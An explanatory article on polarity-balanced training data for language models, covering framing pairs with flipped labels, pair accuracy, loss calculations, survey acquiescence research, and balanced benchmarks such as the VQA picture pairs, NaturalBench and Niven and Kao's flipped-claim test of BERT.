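# Polarity-balanced training data: pairing positive and negative questions so that a model cannot learn a constant answer

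## What is a constant-answer shortcut, and what does it mean to balance polarity?

Polarity balancing is a way of writing questions with two possible answers, such as yes/no questions, for training or testing a language model. The question writer asks about each fact twice, in forms with opposite correct answers, so that a model that always gives the same answer gets half of the questions wrong. The technique matters most in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers take a model trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples made for one purpose. Each example pairs a question with a label, the answer that counts as correct. Training compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the label slightly more probable.

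The model is scored only on its answer, not on how it reaches it. Suppose a developer wants a model that checks statements against documents, and collects 100 training questions, 90 of which are labeled "yes". A model that always says "yes" scores 90%. The model can also learn this rule quickly, because any adjustment that makes "yes" more probable on every question improves its results on 90 examples at once, while comparing a statement with a document is much harder to learn. If the developer then tests the model on new questions from the same source, a similar share will probably be labeled "yes", and the model will again score near 90%.

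A shortcut is a rule that fits the training labels without doing the task the data were meant to teach. The simplest is a constant answer, such as always "yes" or always "A". Plain accuracy can hide this shortcut, but balanced accuracy reveals it by averaging the score on the "yes" questions with the score on the "no" questions. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Models can come close to giving a constant answer before any fine-tuning. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the small open model Mistral-7B answered "SUPPORTS" to 88% of 999 claims and correctly labelled only 19% of those whose answer was "REFUTES", for a balanced accuracy of 56%.

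### The framing pair

If a notice on a library door gives Sunday opening hours, a question writer can ask about the proposition "the library opens on Sundays" in two ways.

| Framing | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Is it true that the library opens on Sundays? | Yes |
| Negative | Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | No |

The polarity of a question is whether it asks about a proposition (positive framing) or its opposite (negative framing). The two rows form a framing pair because they use the same proposition with opposite polarity, so their correct answers are opposite. The library's hours and the notice are the same in both rows. The change from "yes" to "no" in the last column is called the label flip.

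A question's polarity depends on the proposition the writer starts from and has little to do with whether the question contains a "not". If the writer starts from "The library is open on Sundays", then "Is the library closed on Sundays?" is a negative framing, even though it contains no negation. Flipping the label requires the two questions to be exact opposites. "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" don't qualify, because the right answer to both is "no" if the soup is lukewarm, and flipping the label would then introduce an error into the data.

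Every yes/no question has a polarity, even if its writer never thought about it. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark on how wording affects answers, has neutral versions of its questions only in multiple-choice and open-ended form, because a yes/no question has to name one of the two options. Writers seem to name the positive one by habit. *DeFrame* (2026) describes a fairness benchmark with 9,450 yes/no questions about decisions on people. "Yes" was supposed to mean the favourable outcome in all of them, but a check found 270, just under 3%, where it meant the unfavourable one. The researchers then paired each question with one of opposite polarity, keeping the description of the person and reversing only the final question.

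A framing pair affects two other shortcuts differently. A content-only rule answers from the truth of the proposition and ignores the polarity of the question, so it would give "yes" to both library questions. One decision model in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) behaved much like this. Putting "Is it false that" in front of a question left its output probability essentially unchanged, so its accuracy fell from 64% to 36%. A framing-only rule ignores the proposition and answers "yes" whenever the question contains "true" and "no" whenever it contains "false".

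The framing-only rule gets both rows of the table right, and it would get every row right in a data set where all the propositions are true, however carefully the questions were paired. A model that follows this rule changes its answer word to fit the question's framing, but its verdict is constant because it treats every proposition as true. Framing pairs therefore also need truth balance, meaning equal numbers of true and false propositions within each polarity.

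### Four kinds of balancing

"Balanced data" can refer to several controls, and a data set can pass one while failing the others. The table compares polarity balancing with three controls that are easy to confuse with it.

| Control | What varies | What stays fixed | Constant answer it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity balancing | Whether the question asks for the proposition or its opposite | The proposition and the evidence | The same word for every question, even for every question about one proposition |
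| Equal numbers of each label | Which questions go into the set | The wording of each question | The same word across the whole set |
| Option-order balancing | The order of the answer options | The question, the evidence and the correct option | The same position or letter, such as always "A" |
| Changing the evidence | The document or picture | The question | The same answer to a given question, whatever the evidence |

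Equal numbers of each label is the easiest of the four to achieve. A developer with 90 "yes" questions and 10 "no" questions can discard 80 "yes" questions or write 80 more "no" questions, and the accuracy of a constant "yes" drops from 90% to 50%. But this balances only the totals. If all the questions about libraries have the label "yes" and an equal number about swimming pools have the label "no", a model can still answer from the word "library". With framing pairs, each proposition about a library produces one "yes" question and one "no" question, so the word "library" alone predicts neither label. A set made entirely of framing pairs automatically has equal numbers of each label, though equal numbers alone don't require framing pairs.

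Option-order balancing addresses a model's preference for an answer's position. If a multiple-choice question offers "A. Open, B. Closed", the developer also includes a version with "A. Closed, B. Open", so a model that always picks A is right half the time. Similarly, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) told the model to answer "Yes or No" in one version of the instructions and "No or Yes" in another, then averaged over the two. Reordering doesn't correct a preference for the word "yes", because the model can still pick that word in either position. To address that preference, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of questions that end in "right?", replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which word. For one model, MythoMax, this reduced the measured effect of adding "right?" from 32 points to 4, so most of the effect apparently came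 from the answer words.

If the options are always listed as "A. Yes, B. No", balancing polarity also prevents a model from learning a constant "A", because "A" always means "yes". A developer needs both controls to tell whether a biased model prefers the letter "A" or the word "yes".

Changing the evidence is the control that looks most like polarity balancing, since it also yields two examples with opposite labels. The developer keeps the question "Does the library open on Sundays?" and adds a second notice that says the library is closed that day, so the answer is "yes" with the first notice and "no" with the second. A model that has memorised an answer, or guesses one from how libraries usually operate, gets one of the two wrong. Framing pairs would not catch that model, because it could assume that the library opens on Sundays and answer "yes" to the positive framing and "no" to the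 negative one without reading the notice. But changing only the notice does not test whether the model can handle the negative framing, so a developer has reason to use both controls when the task is to read evidence. The pair of notices also makes the proposition true once and false once, which is truth balance for that proposition. Questions about general knowledge have no evidence to change, so truth balance has to come from the choice of propositions.

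### Acquiescence and reverse-keyed items

Examiners and survey researchers encountered the constant answer long before there were language models to train. They call the most common form acquiescence, a tendency to answer "true", "yes" or "agree" whatever the statement is. It is one kind of response bias, which covers any preference for an answer word, a position or a verdict that holds regardless of the question. *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions* (Van Heerden and Hoogstraten, 1979) tested 197 Dutch psychology students with a form that contained only answer options. The students favoured "yes", "true" and "satisfied" over "no", "false" and "dissatisfied". The position of the options made no difference, although it had in the 1954 experiment that the study repeated, so people too can prefer a word without preferring a position on the page.

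*The Persistence of Erroneous Assent in True-False Tests* (Sweeney, 1942) describes a 1934 study by Howard McClusky, who counted 1,796 errors on false statements and 1,174 on true ones in the final examinations of four University of Michigan courses. Those counts are weak evidence of a bias toward answering "true" unless the examinations had similar numbers of true and false statements. McClusky controlled for this in an experiment with two forms of an 80-statement test. Each form was half true and half false, and every statement that was true in one form was false in the other. Two of the four sections of a class took the first form and two took the second, so subject matter could not explain any difference in errors between true and false statements. This design is effectively a label flip, with the two versions of each statement given to different groups of students.

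Messick explains in *Response Sets*, an encyclopedia article on test-taking habits, that acquiescence has most of its effect when people do not know the answer. A student who guesses "true" when in doubt gets the true statements right without knowing the answers. False statements should therefore separate strong students from weak ones better than true statements do, a consequence that Messick credits to a 1942 paper by the psychologist Lee Cronbach. *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024) found a similar pattern in self-descriptions. Questionnaire items where disagreement raises the score predicted results on a standardised test of language and mathematics almost twice as well as items where agreement raises it, and the gap narrowed after a correction for acquiescence.

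Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, define reverse-keyed items as those whose scores the researcher must reflect about the midpoint of the scale so that all items point the same way. One of their questionnaires includes both "Generally speaking, I feel pleased with myself" and "Generally speaking, I feel annoyed with myself", each answered from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree). Someone who marks 6 on everything gets a 6 for the first item and, after reflection, a 2 for the second, so their average is 4, the middle of the scale. Without the reversed item, their average would have been 6, which would have looked like high self-esteem.

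That is an improvement, but a score of 4 still doesn't measure the person's self-esteem. The balanced questionnaire cancels the habit's effect on the total but leaves the habit unchanged. The analogy between a survey and a fine-tuning set is loosest here, because training data can change the habit itself. The labels on the negative half contradict the habit while the model is still learning.

Reversed items also introduce errors. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, found that about 20% of responses fell on the same side of the scale for an item and its reversal. Difficulty explained the pattern of errors and response times better than acquiescence or inattention, neither of which fitted it. A reversed item takes more mental steps to compare with what one believes. Weijters and his co-authors found that carelessness also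 plays a part, because some people answer from their idea of what the questionnaire is about and miss that an item is reversed. In their second study, of 595 American adults, people who failed an attention check were more inconsistent between regular and reversed items. *More than just noise* cites simulations in which careless answers to the reversed items from only 10% of respondents were enough to make a standard statistical test reject a correct one-trait model and suggest a second trait that did not exist.

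Psychometricians disagree about whether to use reversed items. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, would drop them almost entirely. They analysed a 20-item fatigue questionnaire, half of it reversed, from 700 patients with bowel disease. They found no sign that the reversals had prevented response bias, and concluded that ten items worded in one direction would produce fewer mistakes. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, would keep using reversed items, with caution. Much may depend on the wording. Van Sonderen and his colleagues distinguish reversal by negation ("I am not healthy") from reversal by an opposite word ("fit" for "tired"), and the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* warn that a simple "not" is more likely to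 confuse respondents. A wrong answer to a negative question can therefore come from a preference for "yes" or from trouble with the negation, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

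## Why does flipping the question and its label defeat a constant answer?

The label of each question in a framing pair depends on whether the proposition is true and on the question's polarity. The label is "yes" for a positive question about a true proposition or a negative question about a false one, and "no" otherwise. For example, "Is it false that the library opens on Mondays?" has the label "yes" if the library is closed on Mondays. Logicians call this kind of rule an exclusive-or (XOR). Changing either input alone always changes the label, so a model that uses only one of them can't work out the label in general.

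That leaves four kinds of question. The table gives the label of each and how three shortcuts fare on it.

| | True proposition, positive framing | True proposition, negative framing | False proposition, positive framing | False proposition, negative framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Constant "yes" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Content-only rule | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
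| Framing-only rule | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Every shortcut answers exactly two of the four kinds of question correctly, so its score depends on how many of each kind the developer includes. If all four kinds are equally common, every shortcut scores 50%.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a small example of this balancing in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, using four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" have a positive label, while "very bad" and "not good" have a negative one. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the combination of words always does. Balancing the combinations as well would leave nothing to learn. They also point out that a model can fit these examples by memorising them, in which case it will get "not very good" wrong. Framing pairs have the same weakness, so a developer has to test the model on propositions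 that weren't in the training set.

*FramingQA*, a current benchmark, covers all four kinds. Its yes/no questions, at least 54 for each text, name either the correct option or a wrong one, each in a plain and a negated form.

XOR is also harder to learn than it looks, because adding separate points for truth and framing can't produce it. Suppose a model adds *a* points if the proposition is true, *b* points if the framing is negative and *c* points in every case, then answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The two "yes" cells of the table require *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0, which together give *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The two "no" cells require *a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *c* < 0, which together give *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0. These results contradict each other, so no choice of points gets all four cells right. A points system can get at most three right, for instance by judging the proposition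 correctly when the framing is positive and answering "no" to everything negative. If the cells are equally common, that gives 75% accuracy, so a model that scores near 75% may have learned only half of the task.

### What each rule scores

Suppose a share *q* of the propositions are true and the developer asks each one in both framings. The scores below are calculated from that design and are not experimental results.

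A model that always answers "yes" is right on the positive question about each true proposition and the negative question about each false one. That is one of the two questions per proposition, so its accuracy is 50% whatever the share of true propositions, *q*. The content-only rule is right on every positive question and wrong on every negative one, so its accuracy is also 50%. The framing-only rule, which answers "yes" to positive questions and "no" to negative ones, gets both questions right when the proposition is true and both wrong when it is false, so its accuracy is *q*. The reverse rule has an accuracy of 1 − *q*.

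| Rule | Accuracy, *q* = 0.5 | Accuracy, *q* = 0.9 | Accuracy, *q* = 1 | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Content-only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Framing-only | 50% | 90% | 100% | *q* |
| Framing-only, reversed | 50% | 10% | 0% | 1 − *q* |
| Flipping a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reading both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A constant "yes" would also have scored 90%, the figure in the framing-only row, if the developer had asked only the positive questions. Flipping the questions leaves the imbalance between true and false propositions in place, and only truth balance (*q* = 0.5 within each polarity) removes it.

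The 50% in the content-only row holds even if the model misjudges some propositions. If it judges a share *a* of them correctly and ignores the framing, it scores *a* on the positive questions and 1 − *a* on the negative ones, which average to 50%. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* measured a drop under "Is it false that" that fits this pattern in all four of its decision models. The most accurate, VON, fell from 74% to 26%. The other three started between 64% and 66% and also averaged within a point of 50% over the two framings. A balanced test would have given all four models nearly the same score even though VON was clearly the best at judging the propositions, so it's worth reporting accuracy for each framing separately.

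### Pair accuracy

With truth balance, all the failing rules have 50% accuracy, but they differ in pair accuracy, the share of framing pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. A constant answer always gets exactly one question in each pair right, so its pair accuracy is zero. Answering by coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time. The framing-only rule gets both right for every true proposition, so its pair accuracy is 50% when half the propositions are true.

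*MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that take images as input, uses a closely related measure called accuracy+. Each image has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and accuracy+ counts an image as correct only if the model gets both right. The two questions don't have to be about the same proposition. The score for each part of the benchmark is accuracy plus accuracy+, with a maximum of 200. A model that always says "yes" would score 50, below the average of 75 for random guessing.

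Real models usually answer some questions reliably and fall back on a habit for the rest. Suppose a model answers both questions correctly for a share *k* of propositions and says "yes" to everything else. Its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, but its pair accuracy is *k*. If *k* is 60%, accuracy is 80% and pair accuracy is 60%. If the model instead guesses each remaining answer at random, pair accuracy slightly overstates *k*, at 70%.

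The framing-only rule has high pair accuracy when most propositions are true, reaching 90% at *q* = 0.9. Computing pair accuracy separately for true and false propositions exposes the rule, which scores 100% on the true ones and 0% on the false ones.

### The same comparison in training loss

Fine-tuning usually minimises log-loss and doesn't directly maximise accuracy. The log-loss for each question is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A shortcut matters in training to the extent that it lowers this loss.

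If a training set contains only positive questions and 90% of them are labelled "yes", the best constant prediction is a 90% probability of "yes", which gives an average cross-entropy loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325 nats per answer. Once the developer adds the negative questions, half the labels are "no", and the best constant prediction is 50%, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A constant 90% prediction would now give a loss of about 1.204 nats. Each training example pushes the model's preference for "yes" up or down in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the label. At a 90% prediction, that gap is 0.1 when the label is "yes" and 0.9 when it is "no", so each pair pushes the model away from "yes" nine times as hard as towards it. The two pushes cancel only when the prediction reaches 50%.

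When 90% of the propositions are true (*q* = 0.9), the best prediction from framing alone is "yes" with 90% probability for a positive framing and 10% for a negative one. Its expected loss is about 0.325 nats, equal to that of the constant prediction before the flip. Training still favors this shortcut, because its loss is 0.368 nats per answer lower than that of always predicting 50%. This advantage shrinks quickly as the share of true propositions approaches 50%. It is only 0.020 nats at 60% and zero at 50%, so small departures from an even split should matter much less than large ones.

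In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn the best constant prediction, which matches the label frequencies and ignores the input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, provided that the network has a bias term (an adjustable number that doesn't depend on the input). These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data fastest, and a bias term strengthens the pattern that all examples share. Convolutional networks trained on images went through the same phase, and so did people who spent three days learning a category task. In a set of framing pairs the label frequencies are even, so this early phase would leave a model with no preference between "yes" and "no" instead of a preference for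 "yes". This is an extrapolation, since none of the networks studied was a pretrained language model.

A model can keep relying on an imperfect shortcut even when reading both the proposition and the framing would bring the loss to zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this kind of failure in a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature always matched the label, another was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but it scored under 40%, worse than guessing, on new examples where the large feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the large feature for most training examples and effectively memorised the exceptions by fitting their noise.

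A set of framing pairs with 90% true propositions resembles this experiment, with the framing as the 90% feature and the false propositions as the exceptions. The correct rule may be even harder to find in the framing pairs, since no single input feature carries the answer. But the experiment's result depends on the shortcut feature being large enough compared with the perfect one, and a linear model can't show how strongly a language model responds to the word "false". In both cases, a perfect score on the training set doesn't show that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

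### If truth is already balanced

If equally many propositions are true and false, a constant answer already scores 50% on the positive questions, because half of them have the label "no". Adding the negative questions doesn't change that score, so a developer doesn't need to flip anything to defeat a constant answer.

| Training data | Constant "yes" | Content-only | Framing-only |
|---|---|---|---|
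| Positive questions only, 90% true | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Positive questions only, 50% true | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both framings, 90% true | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Both framings, 50% true | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Flipping does change the content-only column. When every question is positive, a model can ignore the framing without losing accuracy, so training does not push it to learn how "Is it false that" affects the answer.

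*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes positive-only, truth-balanced training data. The researchers generated 385 factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct reply and once with an incorrect one, for 770 examples. The user then asks whether the previous reply was true, and the model must answer honestly. A constant "yes" is right in only half of the examples, so the design rules it out without any negative questions. But these labels alone wouldn't teach the model to answer "Was your previous response false?", because a model could fit all 770 examples by saying "yes" when the reply was correct and "no" when it wasn't, while ignoring how the question is worded.

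Researchers who look for signs of truth inside language models have run into the same ambiguity. They record a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a text) and look for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers, that separates true statements from false ones. If all the statements are affirmative, such a direction could track either the truth of the whole statement or the truth of the proposition inside it, since the two always agree. The two differ in negated statements such as "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the proposition inside it, that Paris is in France, is true.

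*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the truth of a whole statement from the truth of the proposition inside it by putting each fact in four forms: affirmative or negated, and true or false. It subtracts the average activations for false statements from those for true ones, separately for each polarity. Each difference combines a part *g*, which comes from the truth of the whole statement, and a part *c*, which comes from the truth of the proposition inside it. The difference is *g* + *c* for affirmative statements and *g* − *c* for negated ones, because a true negated statement contains a false proposition. Adding the two differences cancels *c*, and subtracting one from the other cancels *g*. *Truth is Universal* (2024) used the same pair of directions earlier and trained its classifiers on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

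Both signals seem to exist. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that corresponds to *c* classified affirmative statements correctly and their negations the wrong way round, as a content-only rule would. At layer 7, an early layer, it accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, against about 10% for the direction that corresponds to *g*. By the middle layers, the *g* direction accounted for more. This suggests that the model represents the proposition first and combines it with the "not" later. It would also explain why a content-only rule is an easy mistake to make, since to reach the right answer the model has to compute most of what that rule uses.

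### When every item has the same underlying answer

Flipping is least useful at *q* = 1, where the training labels are the same whether the model follows the framing-only rule or reads both. Developers can end up at *q* = 1 when they train a model to hold one fixed stance. For example, *Consciousness Cluster* reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to say that it is conscious and has feelings, while still identifying as an AI. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions, and every answer in a set reflects that set's self-conception.

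Suppose a developer writes 300 propositions that are true under the stance, such as "you have feelings", and asks each one with both "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". Of the 600 labels, 300 are "yes" and 300 are "no", so the set looks balanced and a constant answer gets 50%. But a model can score 100%, with a loss of zero, by answering "yes" to every "Is it true that" question and "no" to every "Is it false that" question. It would then also answer "yes" to "Is it true that you are a human being?"

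The remedy is to add propositions that the stance rejects, again in both framings.

| Part of the set | Proposition | "Is it true that ...?" | "Is it false that ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | You have feelings | Yes | No |
| Original | You are conscious | Yes | No |
| Added | You are a human being | No | Yes |
| Added | You can read the user's thoughts | No | Yes |

With 300 added propositions, the set has 1,200 questions and the framing-only rule's accuracy falls to 50%, with a loss of 0.693 nats per answer. The stance is unchanged because the original questions keep their labels. Adding only 33 propositions would not be enough, because the rule would still be about 90% accurate, and the experiment by Puli and colleagues suggests that a model could keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

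The choice of added propositions also matters. Rewording the original claims as "you lack feelings" and "you are not conscious" would supply plenty of "no" labels for "Is it true that", but a model could fit those by agreeing with every claim that it has something and rejecting every claim that it lacks something. It would then still claim a human body if asked. If all the added propositions were about bodies, the model could instead agree with every claim about its mind. The table therefore includes mind-reading, a mental ability that the model lacks under the stance.

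Some experiments limit what the added propositions can be about. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tested which preferences would emerge from a self-conception alone, so it removed every training example that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a claim about consciousness. A developer working under that restriction couldn't use "you want to be switched off" as a contrast, even with the label "no", because denying a preference also gives the model information about its preferences. The false propositions would have to be about plain facts of identity.

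## What did the first balanced datasets reveal?

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers working on questions about pictures and on arguments found that models were scoring well on published datasets without doing the task, and they built balanced versions to measure the problem. The models were small by current standards, and their scores don't show what a model can do now. The comparisons are still useful because the researchers tested the same models on unbalanced and balanced data. The work on arguments is much closer to polarity balancing because researchers reversed the claim, whereas in the work on pictures they kept the question and changed the picture so that the answer changed.

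### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question about it and gives a short answer. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) studied yes/no questions about clipart scenes. Always answering "yes" scored 69%, and a network given only the question, without the picture, scored 79%.

The network could beat a constant "yes" because the opening words of a question often predicted the answer. "Yes" was correct for 97% of questions that began "is there a fire", and "no" was correct for 98% of those that began "are there leaves on", apparently because people asked about leaves only when the tree had none. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) described the same pattern in questions about photographs. The question writers could see the picture and mostly asked about things in it, so "yes" was correct for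 87% of questions that began "Do you see a".

Both teams tried to pair every question, with the same wording, with one picture for which the answer was "yes" and another for which it was "no", because balancing the answers only across the whole set would not have fixed this problem.

Zhang and colleagues paid online workers to change the answer to each question by editing its clipart scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph.

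Neither dataset was perfectly balanced. The clipart library had no rain, so no scene could make "yes" the correct answer to "Is it raining?" For 22% of the questions about photographs, workers found no suitable partner, for example because none of the 24 pictures had a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the majority answer among the ten new answers was the same as before. Always answering "yes" still scored 61% on the yes/no questions in the new photograph test set.

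The table gives the clipart results. A constant answer scores well above 50% even on the balanced test, mainly because the scoring rule gives partial credit when the ten human answers to a question disagree. The last two columns count the model as correct only if it answered correctly for both scenes in a pair.

| Model | Unbalanced training and test | Unbalanced training, balanced test | Balanced training and test | Both scenes right, unbalanced training | Both scenes right, balanced training |
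|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 69% | 64% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Question only | 79% | 66% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Question and whole scene | 78% | 66% | 71% | 3% | 23% |
| Question and relevant objects | 79% | 68% | 75% | 10% | 35% |

On the unbalanced test, the two models that saw the scene did no better than the question-only model. All three scored 11 to 13 points lower on the balanced test. Part of that drop could also be because the paired scenes differ only in small details and are harder to tell apart. But this can't explain the question-only model's drop, since it never saw the scenes.

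The pair scores are more revealing. A model that scores 3%, against 25% for a coin flip, is probably giving the same answer to both scenes in nearly every pair. Balanced training raised that model's pair score to 23%, still slightly below a coin flip, although its ordinary score of 71% looks respectable. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) adopted the pair measure for this reason, noting that no other measure gives a score of zero to models that guess from the question.

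Results on photographs were similar. MCB, the model that won a 2016 VQA competition, scored 81% on yes/no questions from the old set and 70% on those from the balanced set. Goyal and colleagues then retrained it on a balanced set about as large as the old one, so that extra data could not explain any gain, and its score on the balanced questions rose to 75%. Training on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised the score to 77%. Another model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer for both pictures in 60% of pairs after unbalanced training and in 49% after balanced training.

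Balanced training taught these models to use the picture more, though still far from reliably. It also lowered scores on the old test. The best clipart model fell from 79% to 73% on that test because it had lost a habit that had raised its score. These experiments changed only the pictures, so none of them tested negative framings.

### Image pairs in a recent benchmark

Balancing the answers for each picture, as the *MME* benchmark does, doesn't guarantee that a model has to look at the picture. *NaturalBench* (2024) found that the answer to one of *MME*'s recurring questions, "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?", is "yes" 97.5% of the time, so a model can usually get it right from the wording alone.

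To test how well a model could answer without the pictures, researchers split six popular benchmarks in half and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only the questions and answers from one half. On the other half, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance, and sometimes as well as LLaVA-1.5, an open model they had fine-tuned with the pictures.

*NaturalBench* balances both the questions and the photographs. Each test group has two photographs and two questions. In the yes/no groups, the answer to one question is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the other question has the reverse answers. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, so a model can't work out the answer from the question or the photograph alone. The two questions don't have to be about the same proposition, so they are not framing pairs.

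The researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions confused existing image-matching models, then had ChatGPT write questions from the captions. They kept a question only if two people agreed on its answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of question and photograph, some of them multiple-choice. Without the photographs, GPT-3.5 scored no better than chance, even after fine-tuning on half of the set.

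| | Accuracy | Both photographs right for a question | Both questions right for a photograph | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 69% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% | 66% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 68% | 69% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86% | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Humans | 98% | 95% | 95% | 92% |

The newest models in the table date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. OpenAI's o3 trailed humans by 11 points on ordinary accuracy but by 37 points on groups with all four answers right. Almost every model scores lower on answering one question correctly for both photographs than on answering both questions correctly for one photograph. The gap is 5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and under 2 points for o3. The researchers attribute it to models repeating their answer to a question when the photograph changes, a milder form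 of the old VQA problem.

They also tested how much of the problem was response bias. A model normally gives the more probable answer. The researchers instead moved the threshold for each question until the two photographs received different answers. GPT-4o's score for answering correctly on both photographs rose from 65% to 94%. It had usually assigned a higher probability of "yes" to the photograph for which "yes" was correct, even when it answered "yes" to both.

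That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because a coin flip's score also rises from 25% to 50% once the two answers have to differ. Nobody could use this method in practice either, since a user who asks about one photograph has no second one for setting the threshold. Fine-tuning is a more realistic remedy. Training on half of *NaturalBench* raised the all-four score on the other half by about 10 points for GPT-4o and 9 for LLaVA-1.5.

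### The argument comprehension task

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built a dataset of 1,970 short arguments from comments on New York Times debates. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, and the model has to choose between the warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. If the reason is "it is raining" and the claim is "you should take an umbrella", the warrant could be "it is bad to get wet". The wrong candidate, such as "it is good to get wet", would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

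People averaged 80% on a sample of the test items, and those with extensive training in logic or argumentation averaged 91%. The best of the original neural networks reached 56%.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The best of their 20 runs scored 77%, three points below the average person. They found this suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world that the dataset doesn't supply.

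They then fine-tuned and tested BERT with parts of each item missing. A model given only the two warrants has no information about which claim they are supposed to support, so its accuracy should be close to 50%. BERT's best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added those gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that surface cues explained the whole 77%.

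That sum is rough because each figure is the best of many runs. The median score was only 57% with the reason added and 50% with the claim added. But a score of 71% from the warrants alone is hard to explain without some kind of cue.

The strongest single cue was the word "not". It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and the warrant with "not" was correct in 61% of those items. Workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to make the correct one. This may explain the pattern, since adding "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence.

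But "not" alone can't account for BERT's score. A model that chose the warrant with "not" where possible and guessed elsewhere would score about 57% across the whole dataset (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5), and about 52% on the test items, where the cue was less reliable. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and in phrases such as "will not". BERT depended less on "not" than their simpler models did, so it had probably learned to combine several cues.

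They had seen a warning sign the year before. In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), an earlier model scored 64.4% with the full argument and 60.6% without the claim, so it kept most of its margin over guessing even though the claim determines which warrant is correct.

### Flipping the claim

The task's design made a balanced test easy to build. The wrong warrant connects the reason to the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one. Niven and Kao added a copy of every validation and test item with the claim negated and the label inverted. The table shows one of their examples, slightly reworded.

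| | Original item | Flipped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not send their users to Google | Every other search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every other search engine sends its users to Google | Other search engines do not send their users to Google |

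The two items work like a framing pair, with the claim taking the place of the question. A model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant for both items, so it scores 50% however strong the cues in the warrants are.

BERT's mean accuracy on this test was 50%, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original, unflipped arguments and used the flipped copies only for validation and testing. The caption of their results table suggests that they flipped the training set too, but they confirm in a correction to their code repository that they did not. The experiment therefore shows that unbalanced training produced a model that hardly used the claim. It doesn't show what balanced training would have produced, or that BERT was incapable of learning the task. BERT could get most of the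 original training items right from the warrants, so training gave it little incentive to learn the task.

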